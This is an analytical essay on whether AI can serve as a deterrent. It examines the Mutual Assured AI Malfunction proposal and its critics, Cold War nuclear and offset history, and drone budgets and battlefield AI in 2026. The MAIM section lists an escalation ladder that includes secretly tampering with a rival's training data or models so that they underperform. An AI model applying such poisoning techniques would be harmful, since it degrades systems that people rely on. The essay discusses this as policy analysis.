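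Schelling worried that if forces were vulnerable, each side might strike first out of fear of the other. Forces that can survive an attack reduce this danger, because a government that expects to keep half its force can wait to find out whether a warning of attack is false.

This is why many strategists came to prefer that each side protect its weapons but leave its cities exposed. If one side could shield its cities, the other's missiles that survived a first strike would no longer deter it from attacking. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 wrote part of this arrangement into law by limiting each superpower to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each.

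Mutual vulnerability was much less useful against smaller provocations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recalls Henry Kissinger's observation in 1957 that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war carried so much risk that it lacked credibility. The United States later looked for more limited options. Of the five conditions, survivable forces met those of effect and survivability, but credibility remained in doubt for anything short of an attack on the homeland.

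In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even a state with a massive lead in AGI could not fully impose its will on a rival capable of a devastating nuclear response. If they are right, nuclear deterrence would survive the arrival of advanced AI, and states would not need a new kind of deterrence to replace it. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on the fear that a large lead in AI would let a state overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

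### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They begin with a state that hands AI research over to AI systems, which then design better successors without human help. They call this an intelligence recursion and think it could turn a small lead into superintelligence.

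Other states would then fear both a leader able to defeat their nuclear deterrents and a superintelligence that nobody controlled, the same two dangers as in the Manhattan Trap. Promises would do little to ease these fears. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

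So rivals would try to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja think they could. The necessary data centres are so large and hot that a state could not easily bury them, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that such an attacker might climb:

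1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project to learn what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data or the model, so that it performs badly for no obvious reason.
3. Open cyberattacks damage the cooling or power systems of the data centres.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the data centres.
5. If all else fails, the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the conflict widens.

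The hope is that every state with a serious AI programme would expect this treatment and so hold back from a bid for dominance. Much of the argument is a forecast of how governments will behave anyway. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates it as a forecast, beginning with what China will expect. Hendrycks and colleagues add advice on how to make the situation less dangerous.

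Most of that advice has a precedent in nuclear strategy. Rivals should discuss the escalation ladder openly, so that a government does not mistake sabotage of one data centre for the start of a war. They should improve their cyberattacks so that they have less need of bombs, and build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Inspections would help them distinguish data centres used to pursue superintelligence from those that serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep advanced chips away from rogue states and extremists, whom the threat of sabotage might not deter.

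### Retaliating for an attack and attacking to stop research

A nuclear deterrent threatens retaliation if the rival uses its weapons. It leaves the rival free to design, build and deploy as many as it likes, and both sides did. MAIM threatens an attack while the rival is still developing the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts are preventive attacks, and their record is mixed.

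This makes restraint harder to define. A Soviet leader who wanted to avoid American retaliation only had to avoid attacking the United States and its allies. Under MAIM, a government has to limit research it values for many other reasons, and private companies do most of that research. If the research is already under way, the threat has to make the government stop it, which is compellence, and Schelling warned that compellence is harder than deterrence.

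The change also reverses Wohlstetter's advice, because he wanted states to protect what they had invested in, and MAIM requires AI projects to stay exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A buried data centre would be the equivalent of a missile shield. Under MAIM, states instead need to protect the spies, hackers and missiles that could disable a rival's project. MAIM, if correct, nearly reverses the argument for investing in AI, because spending on sabotage would deter rivals, while spending on advanced AI would mainly give them something to attack.

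In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford argues that MAIM does not work like nuclear deterrence, and that a state could keep its second-strike force without leading in superintelligence. He and Oscar Delaney also questioned whether retaliation would be reliable and whether the victim of sabotage could identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. They generally find comparisons with the assumptions behind nuclear deterrence unhelpful.

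That is a reasonable defence of MAIM's internal logic. But if MAIM does not rely on what made nuclear deterrence work, the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work. The comparison can help explain MAIM to people who know nuclear deterrence, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as a teaching device.

### Red lines, early attacks and the chance of stopping a determined rival

A rival can comply only if it knows what it must not do. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), emphasizes this point. MIRI works on the risk that superintelligence would escape human control. It agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the basic danger but doubts that MAIM in its original form would be effective or stable. For the threat to work, outsiders must be able to monitor some stage of progress and interrupt it in time. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks an intelligence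 recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years. They also say that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Where a line is vague, governments could clarify it in talks or through small acts of sabotage that signal displeasure.

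The power-grid example does not help Hendrycks and Khoja much. Taking down a grid is a single hostile act, while AI companies automate their research gradually in the normal course of business, and each step makes them more productive. Hendrycks and Khoja count only fully autonomous research as a recursion, but a rival would have to judge from outside when a company had moved from mostly to fully automated research. It is also unclear whether any rival wanted to black out the United States in peacetime, so the threat may have had little to deter.

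The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also warn, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state with poor intelligence might think its rival was close to superintelligence and attack too soon. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that both problems make conflict more likely, but argue that the race to superintelligence would cause them with or without MAIM. They think that a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Talks, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would make such choices less likely.

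They are right that governments do not need a theory to be tempted by sabotage. But they also want norms to change so that governments can justify sabotage more easily, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends better cyber weapons for carrying it out. A government with ambiguous evidence would then have better tools and face less political opposition to using them. If these changes came before inspections were in place, MAIM could make early attacks more likely for some years. The order in which governments adopt the proposals therefore matters, and a government can adopt the dangerous ones without the cooperation from a rival that the attractive ones require.

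*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* uses game theory to argue that MAIM is unstable, claiming that it fails to settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing its own strategy alone. As a general claim this is too strong, because every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one such equilibrium, though the players may have to choose their moves at random. But the equilibrium must also be peaceful for MAIM to keep states safe. In an equilibrium where states sometimes race in secret and sometimes attack on suspicion, all of them would be in danger even though none could do better by changing its strategy alone.

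The deepest disagreement is about whether sabotage would deter anyone who badly wants superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that halts its programme loses the programme, which is roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it. Why not carry on and hope? Let V be the value of getting superintelligence, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and K what the state loses if it does, over and above what it would lose by giving up. Racing is then worth

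(1 − s)V − sK.

If V is 100, K is 5 and sabotage works nine times out of ten, racing is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so the state races. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it, and MAIM's premise is that V is enormous. A state could also repair its data centres and try again, so the attacker might have to succeed repeatedly.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping the rival altogether. If other states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to use safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protecting its projects that could otherwise go to research, and if it pressed on through repeated warnings, it would reveal its intentions. They add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. They also do not believe that a state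 would pursue dominance at all costs against such a response.

In the formula, MAIM relies on the upper rungs of the ladder to raise K. If K were 100 and the chance of sabotage stayed at nine in ten, racing would be worth 10 − 90 = −80, and few governments would try it. But K gets that high only if the attacker threatens something close to war. The rival may doubt that anyone would go so far over a data centre, especially if the attacker would suffer as much in return, which is Kissinger's problem again. MAIM seems more likely to slow a rival and make it careful than to make it give up.

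RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives that draw on the same nuclear history. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, so their strategy is closer to Wohlstetter's thinking than MAIM is.

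The two proposals have opposite implications for protecting data centres. If the United States made its data centres much harder to damage, China would lose some of its power to sabotage an American bid for dominance, which would be destabilising under MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller think resilience gives a government less reason to panic. Which view is right may depend on whether a lead in AI would overturn nuclear deterrence. If it would, rivals have good reason to fear protected projects. Otherwise, both sides can protect their data centres much as the superpowers protected their missiles.

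### How much of the nuclear peace was luck

These comparisons all assume that mutual vulnerability kept the peace. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval.az carried in Russian, argues that people who want to govern AI on the nuclear model give the nuclear order too much credit. It holds that Washington and Moscow often avoided catastrophe only at the last moment, though hotlines, arms control talks and carefully designed deterrent forces usually get the credit for preventing a war between them. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the essay, includes in its headline the warning that luck can run out.

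One of the essay's examples is the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing, because the story depends heavily on what Orlov remembered decades later. On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles.

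*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, begins with a later case, from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, was supposed to report the attack immediately, but he reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

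A long peace is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would still be about 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent. So the record is evidence against a very high annual risk, but we can't tell from it whether the system is safe or has a 1 per cent annual risk, which would probably lead to war within a century.

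Mutual vulnerability mattered as well as luck. Petrov's reasoning depended on it, since an attack with five missiles made no sense against a country that could retaliate with thousands. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both looked for a way out of the crisis because they feared where it was heading. The near misses suggest that fear of retaliation made leaders cautious but gave them little protection against accidents and subordinates acting on bad information.

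MAIM would have a similar problem, because a government could mistake an accident for an attack. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, which is also part of what makes secret sabotage attractive. No AI rivals yet have the decades of practice through which the superpowers learned to interpret each other's alarms.

### Ferguson's case for arms control

Ferguson, by contrast, thinks the Cold War became safer when the superpowers moved from brinkmanship to détente, the relaxation of tension that produced the arms control agreements of the 1970s. He thinks the United States and China should make the same move sooner. The superpowers had survivable forces, but in his account these did not stabilise the arms race without negotiation.

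Ferguson compares the present to the years of the American atomic monopoly. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months. Until then, Ferguson argues, Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and decide to act first. The obvious move would be against Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to resist.

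If Ferguson is right, an American lead could provoke the kind of crisis it is supposed to deter. His prediction about Taiwan depends on Xi seeing matters this way, but he does not show that Xi does. Ferguson proposes an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, and a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos. The United States would have to show more restraint than it does now, and he doubts its current leaders are inclined to.

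He writes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic forces. In 1946, when it was behind and vulnerable, it turned down the Baruch Plan. Yet he argues that China needs to discuss limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack. China has a nuclear force, which Stalin did not have in 1946, and this may make it less afraid to negotiate from behind. Verification was also easier for the superpowers. Their satellites could count silos and submarines, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay notes that nuclear materials are much easier to track than the components of AI.

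## Precision weapons, stealth and AI as a conventional advantage

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had roughly matched the United States in nuclear weapons and had far more tanks and guns in Europe. A threat to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear war was becoming hard to believe, so American officials looked for ways to defeat an invasion without nuclear weapons. They chose guided weapons, stealth aircraft and the sensors and computers needed to direct them. This was an offset strategy, a plan to make up for a rival's larger forces with better technology.

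For about a decade, Pentagon officials have presented AI as the basis of a new offset strategy. They argue that it can deter by denial. If AI helps conventional forces find and destroy an invading army or fleet, a rival that foresees this should see no point in attacking. This claim is more modest than those about superintelligence because it requires neither a sudden leap in technology nor a threat against cities. The Cold War record gives it some support, but the evidence of what Soviet officers feared is much stronger than the evidence of what Soviet leaders would otherwise have done.

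### The first offset and the problem it left

President Eisenhower's New Look policy of 1953 was the first offset strategy, although officials only called it that later. It relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for the battlefield, because matching the Soviet army soldier for soldier would have cost too much. A 1955 NATO exercise called Carte Blanche made the drawback obvious to the Germans. It simulated the use of 335 nuclear weapons, most of them on West German territory, and planners estimated that up to 1.7 million Germans would have died.

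The Soviet army also organised itself to reduce the threat from nuclear weapons. Dima Adamsky explains in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* (2010) that Soviet planners spread their divisions out in successive waves, or echelons, so that a nuclear strike could not destroy many at once. When the offensive began, the echelons would close up at the front, too near NATO's troops for NATO to use nuclear weapons safely. The first echelon would break through and the others would advance through the gaps.

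War on the Rocks' *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes* quotes William Perry, who later became defence secretary, as putting the Soviet advantage in conventional weapons at about three to one. NATO planned to fall back slowly while its troops wore down the attackers with short-range guided missiles. The Department of War's *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*, a 2016 speech probably given by Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, calls this a losing strategy. The plan gave up too much allied territory, and analysts had calculated that NATO units would run out of missiles before they stopped the Soviet tanks.

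### How Assault Breaker was supposed to stop the later echelons

More accurate conventional weapons offered an alternative to relying on nuclear ones. In 1944, about half the bombs dropped by the American Eighth Air Force landed more than 3,500 feet from their targets, so destroying a target took a great many bombs. Such misses mattered less with nuclear weapons. Guided weapons reduced the misses, and American forces used about 10,000 of them in Vietnam in 1972. In 1975, a Pentagon research programme concluded that the United States should pursue conventional weapons with "near zero miss".

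Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, and Perry, who was then in charge of weapons development, made this the second offset strategy. Congress was sceptical and at first put off the funding, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went ahead with money it already had. Its demonstration, Assault Breaker, combined several technologies that would work in sequence:

1. An airborne radar called Pave Mover would find armoured columns far behind the front.
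2. A ground station would process the radar data, choose targets and pass their positions to missile units.
3. A missile would fly to the area and release smaller munitions above it.
4. Each of these munitions would find a tank and home in on it.

War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* describes the strategy's purpose as delaying, disrupting and destroying the rear echelons so that the first echelon would have to fight without support. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Perry testified that American forces should be able to see the important targets on a battlefield at any time, hit any target they could see and destroy any target they could hit. All three steps must work to destroy a target, so their success rates multiply. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, the system destroys about half its targets (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), but if each works half the time, it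 destroys one in eight. A defender could therefore gain a lot by improving the weakest step, and an attacker could make the system much less effective by jamming the radar or putting out decoys.

DARPA spent a little over $200 million on the Assault Breaker demonstration. Parts of the final tests went badly, but in the last one the munitions scored five direct hits on five stationary tanks, which were much easier targets than a moving Soviet column. The Pentagon never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system, but its parts led to the JSTARS radar aircraft and the ATACMS missile. The US Army and NATO each added strikes deep behind the front to their plans in the early 1980s.

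Brown and Perry also backed stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar, and satellite navigation. Perry had to oversee the F-117 stealth attack aircraft himself because some Air Force officers doubted it would work and wanted the money for other aircraft. Brown announced in 1980 that the United States was developing stealth, but the Air Force did not admit that it had the F-117 until 1988, five years after the first squadron was ready for combat. For most of the 1980s the aircraft could therefore have deterred the Soviet Union only through rumour, espionage or Brown's announcement. The Pentagon launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 but did not declare the full system operational until 1995.

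### How Soviet officers reacted

Soviet officers saw the importance of the American programme early. According to Adamsky, Soviet military intelligence warned in 1978 that NATO might be about to achieve a technological surprise. Professional journals began publishing many articles on Western sensors and guided weapons, and by 1980 the General Staff's classified journal was discussing how NATO would use them. In the early 1980s, Warsaw Pact defence ministers considered the new conventional weapons a more ominous change than nuclear weapons had been.

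Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, took the most radical view. He thought that being able to see and strike deep behind the front was a revolution in warfare, and that the Soviet armed forces could not cope with it through small adjustments. In 1984 he said that networks like Assault Breaker, which the Soviets called "reconnaissance-strike complexes", could be almost as destructive as low-yield nuclear weapons.

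The General Staff changed its exercises as well as its theories. The 1983 manoeuvres trained troops for a war in which both sides used guided weapons. From 1984 Soviet forces held very large exercises in strategic defence, after years in which their doctrine had concentrated on attack. Adamsky attributes this shift to the new weapons and notes that it began before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and ordered a more defensive posture for political reasons.

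This is the best evidence that the second offset changed a rival's calculations, because it comes from Soviet officers, many of whom were writing for classified publications and had no foreign audience to impress. It also suggests that a demonstration can affect a rival long before the weapons exist in large numbers. JSTARS and ATACMS were not used in battle until 1991, but American analysts thought that Soviet observers of the earlier Assault Breaker tests gave the United States far more credit than it deserved.

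But the same record shows why the evidence cannot prove that the programme deterred an attack. One Soviet response was to plan a faster offensive, in which armoured formations called operational manoeuvre groups would break into NATO's rear early in a war, before deep strikes could halt the echelons behind them. The Department of War speech lists these groups among the problems the second offset was supposed to solve, while Adamsky describes them as partly a response to it. Soviet forces first practised the concept in 1981. *Ogarkov Tells How Soviets Can Win War in Europe*, a news analysis from the period in the CIA's files, interpreted the marshal's strategy as a plan to beat NATO in a sudden attack without using nuclear weapons. In a crisis, the American programme might have encouraged Soviet commanders to strike early.

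Other causes explain much of what the Soviet Union did next. Soviet theorists had begun writing about a technological revolution in the mid-1970s, before NATO had settled its own plans. Ogarkov wanted a bigger budget to compete, but he quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over Afghanistan and procurement and lost his post in September 1984. The economy could not have produced the weapons he wanted in large numbers, and Gorbachev did not want to pay for them. The Soviet Union might therefore have stayed on the defensive regardless of what DARPA had demonstrated.

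No one has found a case in which guided weapons led Soviet leaders to abandon a decision to invade Western Europe. Both sides also had thousands of nuclear weapons throughout, so even a leader who thought he could win a conventional battle had good reason not to start one. The Pentagon speaker claimed that the second offset strengthened deterrence and "contributed in no small way" to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet writings support the claim that it made Soviet plans harder and more expensive to carry out, which is a real benefit, but they do not show that it prevented a war.

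### The Gulf War as a test of effect

The new weapons had their first large test in Iraq in 1991. Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait the previous August, but the United States had given no clear warning that it would defend Kuwait, so the invasion is weak evidence about whether such weapons deter. He then refused to withdraw while a coalition army assembled in neighboring Saudi Arabia. The threat of force failed to compel him, which shows that a government can badly misjudge a superior enemy or decide to fight it anyway.

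The war was impressive evidence that the weapons were effective. The coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks, and fewer than 150 Americans died in combat. The fighting at Khafji, a Saudi town that Iraqi troops seized at the end of January, came closest to the battle Perry had planned for. Prototype JSTARS aircraft helped detect columns moving up to reinforce those troops, and air attacks broke them up.

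The results were less clear than the famous videos of guided bombs suggested. Only about 8 per cent of the munitions that American aircraft dropped were guided. The Pentagon claimed that F-117s had hit 80 per cent of their targets, but in 1997 the US General Accounting Office put the figure between 41 and 60 per cent. Aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's Scud missiles and their launchers without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology produced such a one-sided result because the Iraqis made themselves easy targets through basic mistakes, such as failing to post adequate sentries and digging poor fighting positions.

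The Department of War speech stresses training, doctrine and organisation. The speaker was confident that American forces would have beaten Iraq regardless, but thought it far from certain that they would win the way they did. Air Force planners had been reluctant to rely on guided weapons because Europe was so often cloudy, and a small group of officers had to combine satellites, stealth aircraft and a central command post in a single campaign. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do, but this history suggests that such a lead can be worth much less if the armed forces have not learned to use it.

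### What attackers seem to care about

John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) examines why some leaders attack and others hold back, drawing particularly on the start of the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars. He found that leaders are most likely to attack when they expect a quick and decisive victory, and that deterrence usually holds when they expect a long war of attrition. Hitler wanted to invade Western Europe in the autumn of 1939, for example, but his generals objected to a plan that would probably have led to a stalemate. Their resistance faded after they adopted a new plan to drive tanks through the Ardennes forest and cut off the Allied armies. Germany attacked in May 1940 with fewer tanks than its opponents.

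Mearsheimer's finding helps explain how the second offset could have deterred. The weapons could discourage a Soviet attack by making victory slow and uncertain, even if they did not make it impossible. In Snyder's calculation, they reduced p, the attacker's estimate of its chance of winning, by removing the quick route to victory. AI could help a defender in the same way, but an attacker could also use it to plan faster, hide its preparations and coordinate a surprise, which would raise p. The effect on deterrence therefore depends on which side uses AI better, and even more on which side the attacker expects to use it better.

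Statistical evidence points in a similar direction, with some complications. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third, the defender, tried to protect the target. They modelled the attacker as comparing the expected value of attacking with that of holding back. By their count, the defender succeeded in 31 cases. Success was more common when the defender had close economic and political ties to the target and when the military balance near the likely battlefield favoured the defender. Neither a formal alliance nor the overall strategic balance was systematically associated with success.

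If this is right, a general lead in AI would do little for deterrence unless it changed the military balance where an attack might happen. For the United States and China, the balance in the waters around Taiwan would matter more than the number of data centres in Texas. The importance of economic ties also suggests that an attacker judges whether the defender cares enough to fight, and better weapons cannot settle that question.

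Later research makes these results less certain. In *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006), Signorino and Tarar built their statistical test from a model of the two sides' decisions. They agreed that the balance of forces and trade mattered, but found that alliances and nuclear weapons did too. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected in 1990 that most of Huth and Russett's cases were not deterrence, because they found no evidence that the supposed attacker meant to attack or that the supposed defender tried to stop it. Vesna Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) examines problems with how researchers select their cases. As with Sechser and Fuhrmann's threats, the easiest successes may be missing from the data, because a thoroughly deterred rival never starts a crisis.

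### From the Third Offset to the drone budgets of 2026

China also learned from the Gulf War, and by 2014 it had spent two decades building missiles and other weapons to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this as China's own offset strategy. Robert Work argued for a third American offset in a speech that August, and the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a programme in November. According to the 2016 Pentagon speech, the third offset was based on AI and autonomy, which would let people and machines work together in faster and more powerful networks. DARPA had already tried to build military AI in the 1980s through its Strategic Computing Initiative, but the technology was much less capable then.

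In the 1970s, the second offset set American guided weapons against a Soviet military that had more tanks but could not yet build comparable networks. China, by contrast, already has guided weapons, satellites and a strong AI industry, and it can manufacture far more drones than the United States. The first American attempt to produce machines on a similar scale, the Replicator programme of 2023, was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years and by most accounts delivered hundreds.

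The sums requested since then are enormous. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) asks for $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, out of a total of $1.5 trillion. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* compares roughly $55 billion for the office in charge of autonomous warfare with about $225 million a year earlier. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down the $53.6 billion:

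| Purpose | Request (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, which lets machines work together, is the part of the drone budget most clearly about AI, and it makes up about 8 per cent of the total. The other lines may fund some AI too, but a person can fly many of these drones by remote control, so the drone budget is a poor measure of American spending on military AI.

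Congress may not provide most of the money. The administration asked for much of it in a separate $350 billion bill. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported in late November 2026 that the bill's prospects were fading before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including $3 billion more for the autonomous warfare group. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons if Congress refuses the rest.

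The Pentagon also wants a new command for autonomous warfare. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating the command requires legislation, although the memo says the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

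Less is public about China. Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026) puts the official budget at 1.91 trillion yuan, or about $277 billion, but gives no figure for AI. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* reports that leading estimates put China's actual military spending 30 to 40 per cent above the official numbers, and that one study puts it at about twice as much. The Georgetown University study *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) used Chinese procurement records to estimate that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, though that figure is now old. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles, but foreign governments could not see how well their software worked.

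### AI on the battlefield

The war in Ukraine offers the clearest evidence that AI can improve a weapon. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot late in an attack, but software that recognises the target can finish the attack without the pilot. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These rates depend on the target, the weather and the enemy's defences, and people still piloted most drones at the time. Even so, a fourfold rise in the hit rate would greatly increase what a drone force can destroy.

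Drones have made it dangerous to move vehicles or troops in the open in Ukraine. Perry wanted Assault Breaker to have roughly the same effect on Soviet columns. Russia invaded in 2022 expecting a quick victory, as Mearsheimer's theory would predict. Drones helped deny it much of what it wanted, but it kept attacking for years despite its losses.

In the Middle East, Iranian attacks forced American and allied troops to fire expensive interceptors at cheap drones, according to Fox News. An Iranian Shahed drone costs perhaps $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, so an attacker could build more than 100 drones for the price of one interceptor. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* praises the skill of American forces in their 2026 operations but says that munitions stocks were too small and that the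 armed forces were slow to learn from modern battlefields. These lessons concern cheap weapons and production as much as AI. They also show that an attacker can benefit from the same technology as a defender.

No government is publicly known to have called off an attack because of a rival's military AI. This may be partly because the technology is recent, since much of the evidence about Soviet thinking came out only years later. But there are reasons to expect AI to be harder to use as a deterrent than Assault Breaker was. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that secrecy and the opacity of AI models make it difficult to show a rival what the models can do. A rival can easily understand a test with five tanks, but how dangerous a drone is can depend heavily on software that the rival cannot inspect.

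Lonergan expects AI to have mixed effects on deterrence. Faster and more autonomous weapons could make a threat more credible, but could also make it harder to assure a rival that it will not be attacked if it holds back. Better intelligence analysis could prevent misjudgements if the models are reliable. She also cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective, which would make an invading force harder to find.

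The most direct successor to Assault Breaker is an American plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invades. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, said in 2024 that he wanted to create an "unmanned hellscape" there to delay an invasion for about a month while other forces arrived. The plan is meant to weaken the hope of quick victory that Mearsheimer identified and to improve the local balance that mattered in Huth and Russett's cases. Chinese military journals or exercises might one day show that it made Chinese planners less confident, as Soviet ones did for Assault Breaker. But showing that China's leaders had wanted to invade and decided against it for that reason would take evidence from the leaders themselves.

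## Electricity, industry and the view that adoption matters more than invention

Electricity changed armies and navies over some 70 years through radios, searchlights, submarines and the factories that built them. Soviet observers could learn something from a test in which five munitions hit five tanks, but nobody could have staged a similar test of electricity. Several political scientists think AI will follow electricity's pattern. They regard it as a general-purpose technology, whose effect on world politics depends much more on how widely a country uses it than on who makes the first breakthrough.

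If adoption matters more than invention, a Manhattan Project for AI would misspend much of its money. A government would do better to train large numbers of ordinary engineers and help hospitals, factories and supply depots use existing AI. But most of the resulting strength would be latent power, meaning the wealth, industry and population from which a state could build military force. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 and lost, which suggests that a state can have enough latent power to win a war without deterring its enemy from starting one.

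### Ding's theory and its three cases

The older account of technology and national power focuses on leading sectors, the new and fast-growing industries of an age. It holds that a state that invents first in such an industry dominates its exports, collects most of the profits and pulls ahead of its rivals while the industry is young. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the big gains from a general-purpose technology come decades after its invention, when it has spread through many industries. The country that spreads it fastest gains most, even if the invention came from elsewhere. In his view, a broad supply of people with the relevant engineering skills helps most, so a country needs good technical colleges even if it has a few brilliant laboratories.

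Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain became the most productive economy in Europe between about 1780 and 1840. Ding gives more weight to the slow spread of iron machinery through many trades than to cotton and steam, the usual explanations. Steam power added little to British productivity before the 1830s. France had scientists and elite engineering schools at least as good as Britain's, but Britain had more mechanics who could install and repair machines and adapt them to new jobs.

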